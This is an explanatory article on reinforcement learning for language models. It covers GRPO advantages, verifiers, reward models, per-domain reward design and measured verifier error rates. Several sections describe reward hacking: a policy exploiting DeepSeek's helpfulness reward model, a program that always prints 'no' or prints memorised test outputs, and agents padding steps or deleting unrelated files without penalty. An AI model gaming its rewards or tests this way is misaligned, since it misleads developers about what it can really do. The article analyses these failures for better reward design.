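# Designing and combining rewards from several domains in reinforcement learning for language models

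## How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling program draws one. Developers first train the network to predict existing text, then usually train it on example answers from people or other models. Reinforcement learning is a further stage that needs no example answers to copy. The model writes its own answers to a prompt, software scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

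The score is the algorithm's only information about what counts as a good answer. For a mathematics problem, the score may come from comparing the final number with the known solution; for code, from running tests; and for conversation, from a second neural network trained on preferences. Developers now train a single model on all these kinds of task, or *domains*, often with several scores for each answer, so designing and combining the scores has become a separate engineering problem.

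### From prompt to update

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because it amounts to a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. A *rollout* is one answer sampled from the policy during training, including any reasoning and tool calls that come before the final answer. The algorithm that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One cycle goes as follows:

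1. The training software draws a batch of prompts.
2. The policy writes G rollouts for each prompt. Those G rollouts form a *group*.
3. A scoring function gives each rollout a number, its *reward*.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of its group. The result is the rollout's *advantage*.
5. The algorithm changes the parameters so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

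The updated policy then writes the next batch of rollouts, and so on for thousands of steps.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward from a partly written answer. DeepSeek argues in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this is hard when a model writes long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. GRPO drops the second network and compares each answer's reward with the group's average instead. The main benefits are that it needs less computation and is easier to use. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close once the researchers tuned it.

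### The advantage, with numbers

Let $r_i$ be the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar r$ the mean reward in its group, and $s$ the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Every worked example here and below uses the sample standard deviation: add up the squared distances from the mean, divide by G − 1, and take the square root.

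Suppose the policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared differences from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each of the other three, which add up to 0.75. Dividing by 3 gives a sample variance of 0.25, and its square root, 0.5, is the sample standard deviation.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
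|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The standard deviation here divides by G − 1, but papers differ on this. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the sample standard deviation, while *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) divides by G, which would turn the same four rewards into advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58. Both conventions give advantages with the same signs and proportions, and for groups of 16 their sizes differ by only about 3 per cent.

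The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so GRPO can only favour some rollouts at the expense of others. A rare success gets a large advantage. With one correct answer among 16, the correct rollout gets 3.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards, their scale doesn't affect the advantages. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 give the same advantages as 10, 0, 0, 0 or 0.01, 0, 0, 0.

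The basic version of GRPO uses one reward per answer, so every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. If a solution contains a false step but still ends on the right number, the update makes the false step more probable along with the rest of the solution. *DeepSeekMath* also reports results for a variant that scores each reasoning step separately. This variant did better than the basic version in the paper's experiments, but it needs a model that can judge individual steps.

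### Groups that give no signal

Now suppose that all four answers are correct. Every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and every reward minus the mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations set all the advantages to zero in this case. Others, such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025), add a small constant to the denominator, which also makes the advantages zero. Either way, the rewards from these four answers don't change the policy.

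A group whose answers all receive the same reward is a *zero-variance group*, whether the answers are all right or all wrong. The calculation gives the same result whether the policy has mastered the prompt, the prompt is much too hard for it, or the scoring program is broken and rejects every answer.

How often this happens depends on the *pass rate*, the share of the policy's rollouts on a prompt that are correct. If the pass rate is $p$ and the reward is simply right or wrong, the probability that a group contains both outcomes is

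$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

as *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* gives it. At a pass rate of 50 per cent, a group of four is mixed 87.5 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent the figure falls to about 34 per cent. Larger groups help, since 16 rollouts at a 90 per cent pass rate are mixed about 81 per cent of the time, but only up to a point: at 99 per cent, even groups of 16 are mixed in only 15 per cent of cases. The figures for 10 per cent and 1 per cent are the same, by symmetry. So as a policy improves on a fixed set of prompts, more and more of the computation spent on writing rollouts buys no update.

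*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls GRPO a natural curriculum because its updates come from prompts at the edge of what the policy can do. That description is fair, but rollouts on other prompts are still wasted, and some developers filter groups instead of relying on this effect. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

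### Clipping and the KL penalty

The advantage gives the direction of an update. Two further devices limit how far the policy moves. Both appear in the full quantity that GRPO maximises, which in the form DeepSeek used for R1 is, for each group,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}\Big]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The two policies differ because developers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts. For R1-Zero, an experimental model described below, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 portions with one update each, so the policy had changed 15 times before it was trained on the last portion.

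*Clipping* limits this drift. With ε = 0.2, if a rollout has a positive advantage and is already more than 1.2 times as probable as when the policy generated it, making it more probable no longer raises the formula's value. If its advantage is negative and its probability has fallen below 0.8 times the original, making it less probable no longer raises the value either. In both cases the rollout stops contributing to the update, although updates from other rollouts may still change its probability. The value of ε varies widely in practice. DeepSeek set it to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, which puts the upper limit at 11 and the lower limit at −9, so the lower limit has no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. The company reports that lower values of ε cut off the update for many tokens and hurt performance, and that higher ones risk instability.

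The *KL penalty* compares the policy with a *reference policy*, a fixed copy from earlier in training. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty is zero when the two models give an answer the same probability and grows as they move apart, so moving away from the reference is worthwhile only if it raises the reward enough to offset the penalty. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. DeepSeek used 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and only 0.001 for R1, where it also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Later work often drops the penalty, as *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* do to encourage exploration. Where developers keep it, the penalty affects training even on a zero-variance group, in which all answers receive the same reward. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-dependent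 part of the formula vanishes in this case and only the KL term remains.

### Verifiers and reward models

GRPO can use rewards from any source. In practice, they come from two kinds of source, and the difference between them affects almost everything that can go wrong later.

A *verifier* checks whether an answer is correct. It may be a rule that compares a number with a reference solution, a program that runs code against tests, or a language model that checks whether an answer matches a reference solution it is given. Reinforcement learning with rewards from verifiers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A *reward model* is a neural network trained to score how good an answer is, usually from examples of which answers people or other models prefer. It is useful where no correct answer exists, as with a poem or advice.

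To build its reward model for helpfulness, for example, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers to the same request. It ran each comparison four times, with the answers in random order because a judge may favour whichever comes first, and averaged the results. It kept only pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers to keep the reward model from scoring answers higher just for being long. This left 66,000 pairs. A separate safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

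Despite this care, the helpfulness reward model was not safe to optimise against. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a run in which the reward from this model kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming problems. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way that its designers did not intend. Verifiers can also be exploited, but all of a reward model's scores are approximations, and a policy trained against such a model for long enough tends to exploit its errors.

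GRPO was first used with a trained reward model. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, this model scored the answers, even though the problems had checkable solutions and the model's own training data came from a correctness rule. Within a year, DeepSeek had switched to scoring answers directly with the rule.

### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed account of the model, followed in September. R1 is the natural starting point for this subject because its reward was very simple and many others copied it.

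The first model, R1-Zero, went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning, without any training on example answers. Its reward had two parts:

$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{acc}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

The *accuracy reward* depended on whether the final answer was correct, as checked by rules and test programs. The *format reward* depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek weighted the two equally. The paper's introduction describes the reward as based solely on correct final answers, but the formula also includes the format reward. DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking with such models in large runs. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination,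 a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

R1-Zero's reasoning, however, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, directly to the other rewards. In a test on a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, language consistency held steady with the reward and decayed without it. Mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores dropped slightly. DeepSeek accepted the drop to make the reasoning more readable, but one test on a small model is weak evidence of how much the reward lowers the full model's scores.

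The second reinforcement learning stage of R1 added general conversation, scored by the helpfulness and safety models. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because it found that using them for longer may lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, gives another possible reason for this order, which is that preference rewards become workable only after earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid. DeepSeek's own evidence is about reward hacking and doesn't test this explanation.

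Outsiders cannot rerun DeepSeek's experiment. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek released neither its training data nor its full configuration, so many replication studies had to work out good choices for themselves. The basic recipe was still easy to adopt. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for an open-source training library, includes a sample configuration for R1-Zero with 16 rollouts per prompt, a KL coefficient of 0.001, and two reward functions, one for accuracy and one for format.

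### Several rewards for one answer, several domains for one model

DeepSeek summarises the reward of R1's second stage in one line:

$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{reasoning}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{general}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{language}}$$

The formula makes little sense as the score for a single answer, because its plus signs cover two separate problems, choosing which reward applies to a prompt and combining several rewards for one answer. In R1's training, a mathematics problem gets a rule-based score and no helpfulness score, while a request for a poem has no correct answer to check and gets a score from a reward model. DeepSeek then adds the language term to whichever score the answer receives.

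When several rewards for the same answer are combined before GRPO computes the advantage, dividing by the standard deviation can have odd effects. Take four rollouts that are all correct and well formatted, with language scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.96. Without the language score, the group would have zero variance. With it, the advantages are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, the mirror image of a group with one correct answer in four. A language lapse in 4 per cent of the words therefore counts against a rollout as much as being the only correct answer in a group of four would count in its favour. Nobody chose this weight, which follows from the formula whenever the more important rewards are equal across the group.

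The other problem is how to combine domains whose prompts and scores differ. R1's training set held about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 66,000 general requests. In GRPO as described above, every rollout in a group answers the same prompt, so mathematics scores are never averaged with helpfulness scores, and the two don't need to share a scale. But the updates from all the groups in a batch change the same parameters, so a domain that supplies more prompts, or more groups with mixed results, has more influence on the model, even if nobody intended this.

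## How the reward for each domain is built

Before GRPO can compare the answers in a group, a program has to give each answer a numerical reward. The program usually extracts the final answer from the text, normalises it (removes differences in notation that don't matter), compares it with a reference answer or runs it, and returns the reward. Suppose the reference answer to a problem is 1/2, and a rollout ends a page of reasoning with 0.50 in a marked box. The program ignores the reasoning, takes 0.50 from the box, converts both answers to the decimal 0.5, finds them equal and returns 1.

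*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes how these steps work in each of the six domains of Guru, a public training set of about 92,000 examples.

| Domain | Examples | What the policy must give | How the verifier checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54,400 | A final answer in a box | Compares text, numbers and algebra |
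| Code | 18,100 | A Python program | Runs it on tests |
| Science | 3,600 | A final answer in a box | A language model compares it with the reference |
| Logic | 6,300 | A solution between two tags | Matches every item in a list |
| Simulation | 3,700 | The input or output of a program | Requires an exact match |
| Tables | 6,100 | A final answer in a box | Uses the mathematics checker |

Every reward in Guru is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. The verifier is a set of fixed rules for mathematics, logic, simulation and tables, test runs for code, and a small language model for science. Cheng and colleagues began with about 685,000 examples and kept fewer than one in seven after removing duplicates, thinning out large sources, and dropping examples that were hard to check or of unsuitable difficulty. Mathematics makes up 59 per cent of the remaining examples and science only 4 per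 cent.

Newer training runs use more kinds of reward. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), NVIDIA's technical report on two open models, describes a run that combines checkable tasks with open-ended conversation. Software called an environment supplies each task, and the training software sends each sample to that environment's verifier or reward model. NVIDIA also trained several specialist models and then transferred their skills to Nemotron 3.5 Super. Across all this training, some rewards are binary, some are continuous scores, and some come from a language model acting as judge.

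### Mathematics and tables

Guru's verifier for mathematics compares an answer with the reference in up to three ways and accepts the answer if any one succeeds. It checks whether the two become the same string after normalisation, whether they convert to the same number, and whether SymPy, a Python library for algebra, can simplify their difference to zero. The third comparison matters when, for example, the reference is x² + 2x + 1 and the answer is (x + 1)². The strings differ and neither is a number, but their difference simplifies to zero.

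Small choices in these steps have large effects. According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), the reliability of widely used verifiers varies by 41 points, mostly because they handle spaces differently.

Rules are also less reliable for answers with a complicated form, so some developers use a language model as judge even for mathematics. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares the two approaches on 168 answers on which Math-Verify, Hugging Face's rule-based checker, and a model judge disagreed. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reached 95 per cent agreement on this set. The researchers picked cases that are hard for Math-Verify, so the result doesn't show how often rules fail on ordinary answers. NVIDIA uses a model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to check both mathematics and science answers when it trains its reasoning specialist.

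All of these checks test only the final answer, so they miss false steps in the reasoning and can't score a proof, which has no final answer. Guru's table questions, which require the policy to find or calculate something from one or more tables, have the same problem. A policy can take a number from the wrong row and still earn the full reward if the number happens to be right.

### Code

Guru's code problems require a Python program, either a single function or a full script that reads input and prints output. The verifier runs the program on up to eight tests, with limits of 30 seconds and 10 gigabytes of memory, and gives a reward of 1 only if the program passes them all. When comparing printed output, it allows small differences in formatting and rounding. Cheng and colleagues dropped every problem whose reference solution failed its tests.

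A program that gives the wrong result on 5 per cent of inputs still passes eight randomly chosen tests about 66 per cent of the time. Tests of this kind also don't measure whether the code is readable, secure or easy to change. Sometimes a program can pass without solving the problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit that found 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks open to cheating.

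### Seven tests out of ten

If a program passes seven of the ten tests in a coding task, the all-or-nothing rule gives it a reward of 0, the same as a program that crashes immediately. Partial credit equal to the share of tests passed would give the first program 0.7.

Partial credit is most attractive when no rollout solves the task. If four rollouts pass 7, 5, 4 and 4 of 10 tests, their binary rewards are all 0 and the group gives no signal. Their partial rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, −0.71 and −0.71, and the update favours the program that passed seven tests.

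That program may be worthless, though. Imagine that the task is to decide whether a route exists between two points, and that the right answer in seven of the ten tests is "no". A program that prints "no" for every input passes seven tests without doing any of the work. If the other three rollouts are honest but flawed attempts, the update reinforces the shortcut most. Even a correct solution in the group doesn't remove the problem:

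| Rollout | Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage | Partial reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.14 |
| Always prints "no" | 7 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.54 |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.84 |

The update makes the "no" program less probable with binary rewards but more probable with partial credit, because its reward of 0.7 is then above the group's average.

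With binary rewards, a policy can no longer earn reward by guessing the most common answer. But if it learns the expected outputs of all ten tests, it can still earn full marks under either rule by writing a program that prints them. Like Guru, NVIDIA used binary rewards for a set of 2,847 problems from past programming Olympiads, where a C++ program earns 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. Rollouts on very hard problems often produce no signal under this rule, so binary rewards depend more heavily on choosing problems of the right difficulty.

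Partial credit makes more sense where quality comes in degrees. One of NVIDIA's specialist models learns to follow objects through a video. Its verifier returns a continuous score that depends on how accurately the model locates the object, whether it recognises when the object is visible, and whether the track is valid and complete. Missing or extra entries lower the score. A predicted position that is slightly off is still useful, whereas a program that fails three tests in ten may be useless. The score doesn't measure whether the model understands what is happening in the video.

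### Science

Answers to science questions are harder to compare. If the reference is "the rate doubles" and the policy writes "it increases by a factor of two", neither a string comparison nor SymPy will find a match. Guru takes its science questions from WebInstruct-Verified, a large collection from the web. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested Hugging Face's mathematics verifier on that collection and found that it recognised only 47 per cent of correct answers.

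Guru therefore uses a language model with 1.5 billion parameters as the science verifier. The policy still puts its final answer in a box, and the verifier judges whether that answer means the same as the reference. Cheng and colleagues made verification easier by keeping only university-level and PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They also removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, because these allow shortcuts, and dropped answers that require extreme numerical precision.

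*OMNI-THINKER* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach to general knowledge questions. It adds 15 plausible wrong answers to each question and has the policy write out the correct answer in full, so a simple string comparison can determine the reward. A blind guess succeeds one time in 16, compared with one in four for an ordinary multiple-choice question. Li and colleagues report that adding the options improved reasoning more steadily than asking the question without any. However, the reward tests only whether the policy can recognise the right answer in a list, not whether it could produce the answer unaided.

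A model judge adds its own errors to the reward. Guru's judge, like the mathematics rules, does not grade the derivation, so a policy can be rewarded for naming the right product of a chemical reaction for the wrong reason. The reward also does not depend on how confident the policy was in its answer.

### Logic puzzles and simulated programs

Guru is strictest with logic puzzles. In a zebra puzzle, for example, the policy has to work out from a list of clues facts such as who lives in which house and who owns which pet. The verifier turns the solution into a list and gives a reward of 1 only if every item matches the reference. Guru's zebra puzzles have at least ten objects with five attributes each, so a rollout that swaps two items but gets everything else right receives no reward. This strictness is easier to justify here than elsewhere because Cheng and colleagues generated each zebra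 puzzle from a known solution, so there is little doubt that the reference is correct.

In the simulation tasks, the policy must work out what a Python program does without running it. It is given either an input and must predict the output, or an output and must find an input that would produce it. The policy writes its answer in JSON, and the verifier accepts it only if it is identical to the reference. This is reasonable for outputs but can be too strict for inputs. If a program squares a number and prints 9, then 3 and −3 are both valid inputs, but only the one stored as the reference earns the reward. Running the program on the proposed input would avoid this error.

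In both domains, the reward doesn't measure how close a failed answer came. It also doesn't distinguish successful answers reached by deduction from lucky guesses, although a lucky guess is unlikely in a large puzzle.

### Instructions and tool calls

Guru has no training domain for instruction following, but the reward usually comes from short programs that check each constraint in a request. For example, "answer in under 100 words, in three paragraphs, without using the word *very*" contains three constraints. The reward can require all three or give partial credit for the share that the answer meets, with the same trade-off as for code tests. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes using such checkers before reinforcement learning to filter the example answers on which the model trains.

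None of these checks measures the quality of the answer, so three short paragraphs of nonsense would pass. The Olmo 3 results are weak evidence that this matters. When the developers extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, the largest model's score rose from 89.0 to 93.8 on IFEval and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, which both test whether answers obey precise constraints. Over the same steps, its score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to general requests, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The run covered several domains at once, so the constraint checks may not have caused the fall.

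Simple tool calls are also easy to check. A tool call is structured text that the model writes to have outside software do something, such as search the web or look up the weather. A verifier can compare the call with a reference call and require the same tool name, parameters and values. If the reference call is for the weather in Paris in Celsius, a call for Paris in Fahrenheit fails, as does a call to a tool that doesn't exist. But this method accepts only the next step in the reference, and many tasks have more than one sensible next step. It also doesn't check what the model does with the result.

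For longer tasks, developers can score the outcome instead. NVIDIA trained its agentic specialist, a model that uses tools over many steps, only on complete tasks in command-line, software and search environments. Each rollout could take up to two hours. Another specialist answers questions about images by cropping, zooming and measuring them. Its main reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, and a second reward penalises malformed and duplicate tool calls. Scoring the outcome lets the policy learn its own way of completing a task, but a rollout that takes 50 unnecessary steps or deletes an unrelated file can score as well as one that does neither, unless the designers check for these problems separately.

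### Conversation

For open-ended conversation, a common choice is a Bradley–Terry model, a type of reward model trained on pairs of answers. It gives each answer $a$ a score $r_a$, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

A lead of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 to 88 per cent. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. In *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), Tencent's Yuanbao team uses such a model to score answers based on web searches. For mathematics, logic and science, the team uses exact matching where possible, and otherwise reward models that judge whether an answer is equivalent to the reference.

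For creative writing, Li and colleagues prompt an existing language model to compare two answers against set criteria, instead of training a reward model. The model returns "preferred", "tie" or "dispreferred".

NVIDIA trains its chat specialist with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. The reward model compares each rollout with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B, scores the rollout on several criteria and averages the scores. For an earlier model, NVIDIA compared the policy's own answers with one another. Using a fixed answer makes scores from different points in training easier to compare, but the scores may become less informative once the policy's answers are nearly always judged better.

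These methods all measure how good an answer looks to a judge. A judge that can't check the facts may prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct but cautious one. None of these rewards measures whether following the advice solved the user's problem.

### Rubrics

A rubric breaks an overall judgement into a list of criteria and can give partial credit even where there are no tests to count. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) created a separate rubric for each of about 10,000 questions from WebInstruct-Verified. They had OpenAI's o3 model write a reference solution to each question, discarded solutions with a wrong final answer, and had o3 turn the rest into weighted criteria. *Factual criteria* cover the final answer and intermediate results, while *process criteria* cover the steps of the reasoning.

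During training, another language model, Qwen3-32B, decides whether a rollout meets each criterion. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 when the rollout meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

There is one exception. A rollout that meets all the factual criteria gets a reward of 1 whatever its process score, so that the policy can solve a problem by a method that the rubric didn't foresee. Here is an invented rubric for a question about a ball rolling down a slope:

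| Criterion | Type | Weight | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct final speed | Factual | 3 | Yes | No |
| Gives the correct starting energy | Factual | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses conservation of energy | Process | 2 | No | Yes |
| States that friction is negligible | Process | 1 | No | Yes |

Both rollouts earn 5 of the 8 points, or 0.625. The exception raises A's reward to 1, while B keeps 0.625 despite its wrong answer. A binary reward would give B 0. Partial credit seems fair if B made an arithmetic slip in an otherwise sound solution. But a policy could learn to mention the right principles in answers that don't solve the problem, much like the program that always prints "no". The rubric also leaves out anything that o3 failed to list.

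Bi and colleagues combine this reward with a second technique in a method called RGR-GRPO. When the best rollout in a group fails any criterion, the policy receives that rollout and the criteria it failed, then writes an improved version that joins the group. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the paper reports relative gains of 7.0 per cent in mathematics, 5.4 in physics, 8.4 in chemistry and 6.6 in general reasoning over a model trained with GRPO and binary rewards from Math-Verify. In percentage points, the gains are about 4.6, 3.4, 3.6 and 2.9.

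The averages over all the benchmarks in the paper's main comparison show how much of this comes from the rubric:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Binary reward from Math-Verify | 52.3 |
| One graded score from Qwen3-32B | 52.7 |
| Rubric reward alone | 53.7 |
| Rubric reward with rewritten answers (RGR-GRPO) | 55.8 |

The rubric reward accounts for 1.4 of the 3.5 points, and the rest appears only when the rewritten answers are added. Even the 1.4 points may overstate the rubric's benefit, because the baseline was trained with Math-Verify, the Hugging Face verifier that missed more than half of the correct answers on WebInstruct-Verified in the test described above. Bi and colleagues removed questions with very long reference answers, which may have made the remaining answers easier to verify, but the baseline probably still learned from many wrong verdicts.

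The single graded score is a fairer comparison because it comes from the same judge. The rubric reward leads it by 1.0 point, a small difference given that the paper reports only the best checkpoint for each method. The process criteria contribute very little of that lead, since the rubric reward reaches 53.5 with factual criteria alone.

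## Checking a domain's reward and data before training

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*). Both errors are easier to trace before a domain joins a mixture, because once several domains train together, a drop in coding scores could come from faulty coding tests or from another domain's reward.

Five checks cover most of what can go wrong at this stage:

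1. Run every reference answer through the verifier that will score the policy.
2. Label by hand a sample of the answers that the verifier accepts and rejects.
3. Remove duplicates, including anything that overlaps with the test sets.
4. Measure the pass rate on each prompt.
5. Train briefly on the domain alone.

How much verifier error a domain can stand depends on how hard the domain is.

### What a 10 per cent error rate does

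Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that are truly correct. The false-positive rate $a$ is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate $b$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns a reward of 1 with probability $1-b$, and a wrong one with probability $a$, so the expected reward is

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + p(1-a-b)$$

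Take a hard domain with $p = 0.05$ and a verifier with $a = b = 0.1$. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are correct and the verifier accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 wrong ones. So 95 of the 140 rewarded answers, about 68 per cent, are wrong. The same verifier does much better in an easier domain:

| True accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong | Share of rejected answers that are correct |
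|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 855 | 5 | 0.6% | 68% |

A correct answer still earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the 68 per cent doesn't mean that the policy learns mostly wrong things. The difference between these average rewards, $1-a-b$, is the same at every accuracy. As long as it is positive and the errors are random, the average update favours correct answers.

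Difficulty also matters when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the hard domain, the false positives raise the standard deviation from about 0.22 to 0.35, so in a large group the lead of a correct answer over a wrong one falls by half, from 4.6 to 2.3. At 50 per cent accuracy, the standard deviation is 0.5 with or without the errors, and the same verifier reduces the lead by only a fifth, from 2.0 to 1.6. At 95 per cent accuracy, the verifier again halves the lead, this time because most of the answers it rejects are correct.

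Wrongly rewarded answers also cause a problem in groups with no correct answer, which make up 44 per cent of groups of 16 at 5 per cent accuracy. A perfect verifier would give every answer in these groups zero, so the groups would not change the policy. With $a = 0.1$, the verifier rewards at least one wrong answer in 81 per cent of them. If it rewards exactly one, that answer's advantage is 3.75, the same as a lone correct answer would get.

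### Measured error rates

Many studies report *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall*, which is $1-b$. Precision is easy to misread because it depends on the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers. Suppose a verifier has a precision of 99 per cent and a recall of 86 per cent on answers from a model that is right 80 per cent of the time. Its false-positive rate is about 3.5 per cent. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 57 per cent on answers from a policy that is right only 5 per cent of the time.

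*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three rule-based mathematics verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model. Precision was above 99 per cent, but recall averaged 86 per cent and dropped to 78 per cent on a set of harder problems. Recall also tended to fall as the models answering the problems improved, because stronger models solved problems with complicated answers that the rules couldn't match. GPT-4o supplied the correctness labels, which agreed closely with human judgements on 1,000 of the answers.

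*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier error, and the table gives some of the rates it collects. The first two rows come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested both verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The last two columns are calculated using the arithmetic above.

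| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | Rewarded answers that are wrong, at 5% accuracy | The same, at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 88% | 29% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 38% | 3% |
| Weak rubric judge, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 68% | 10% |
| Weak rubric judge, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 80% | 17% |

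The rubric judges' rates apply to verdicts on single criteria, not whole answers. The rates for AceMath-7B-RM come from wrong answers that researchers made by corrupting correct ones, so they may not hold for a policy's own mistakes.

Rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers and language models by accepting wrong ones, but the reward model does not follow this pattern. Tests for code usually err by accepting wrong programs. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accept 15.3 per cent of the programs that a longer set of tests rejects, although only about half of these programs were wrong on inspection. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a checker tests and who built it, which is a good reason to measure each domain's verifier instead of using a figure from another domain.

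The largest count of false negatives comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that 38.5 per cent of 226,000 mathematics answers rejected by a widely used rule-based verifier were correct. The most common cause was words in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation. The 38.5 per cent is a share of rejected answers, not a false-negative rate, although the paper's abstract reads as if it were a share of all the model's answers.

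### Training against a faulty verifier

Training can work even when many of the rewards are randomly wrong. Lv and colleagues, whose experiment Gupta and Joshi summarise, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with the rewards reversed on 40 per cent of the questions. Its score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed, even though $1-a-b$ was still 0.4. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to how much noise a given model can tolerate.

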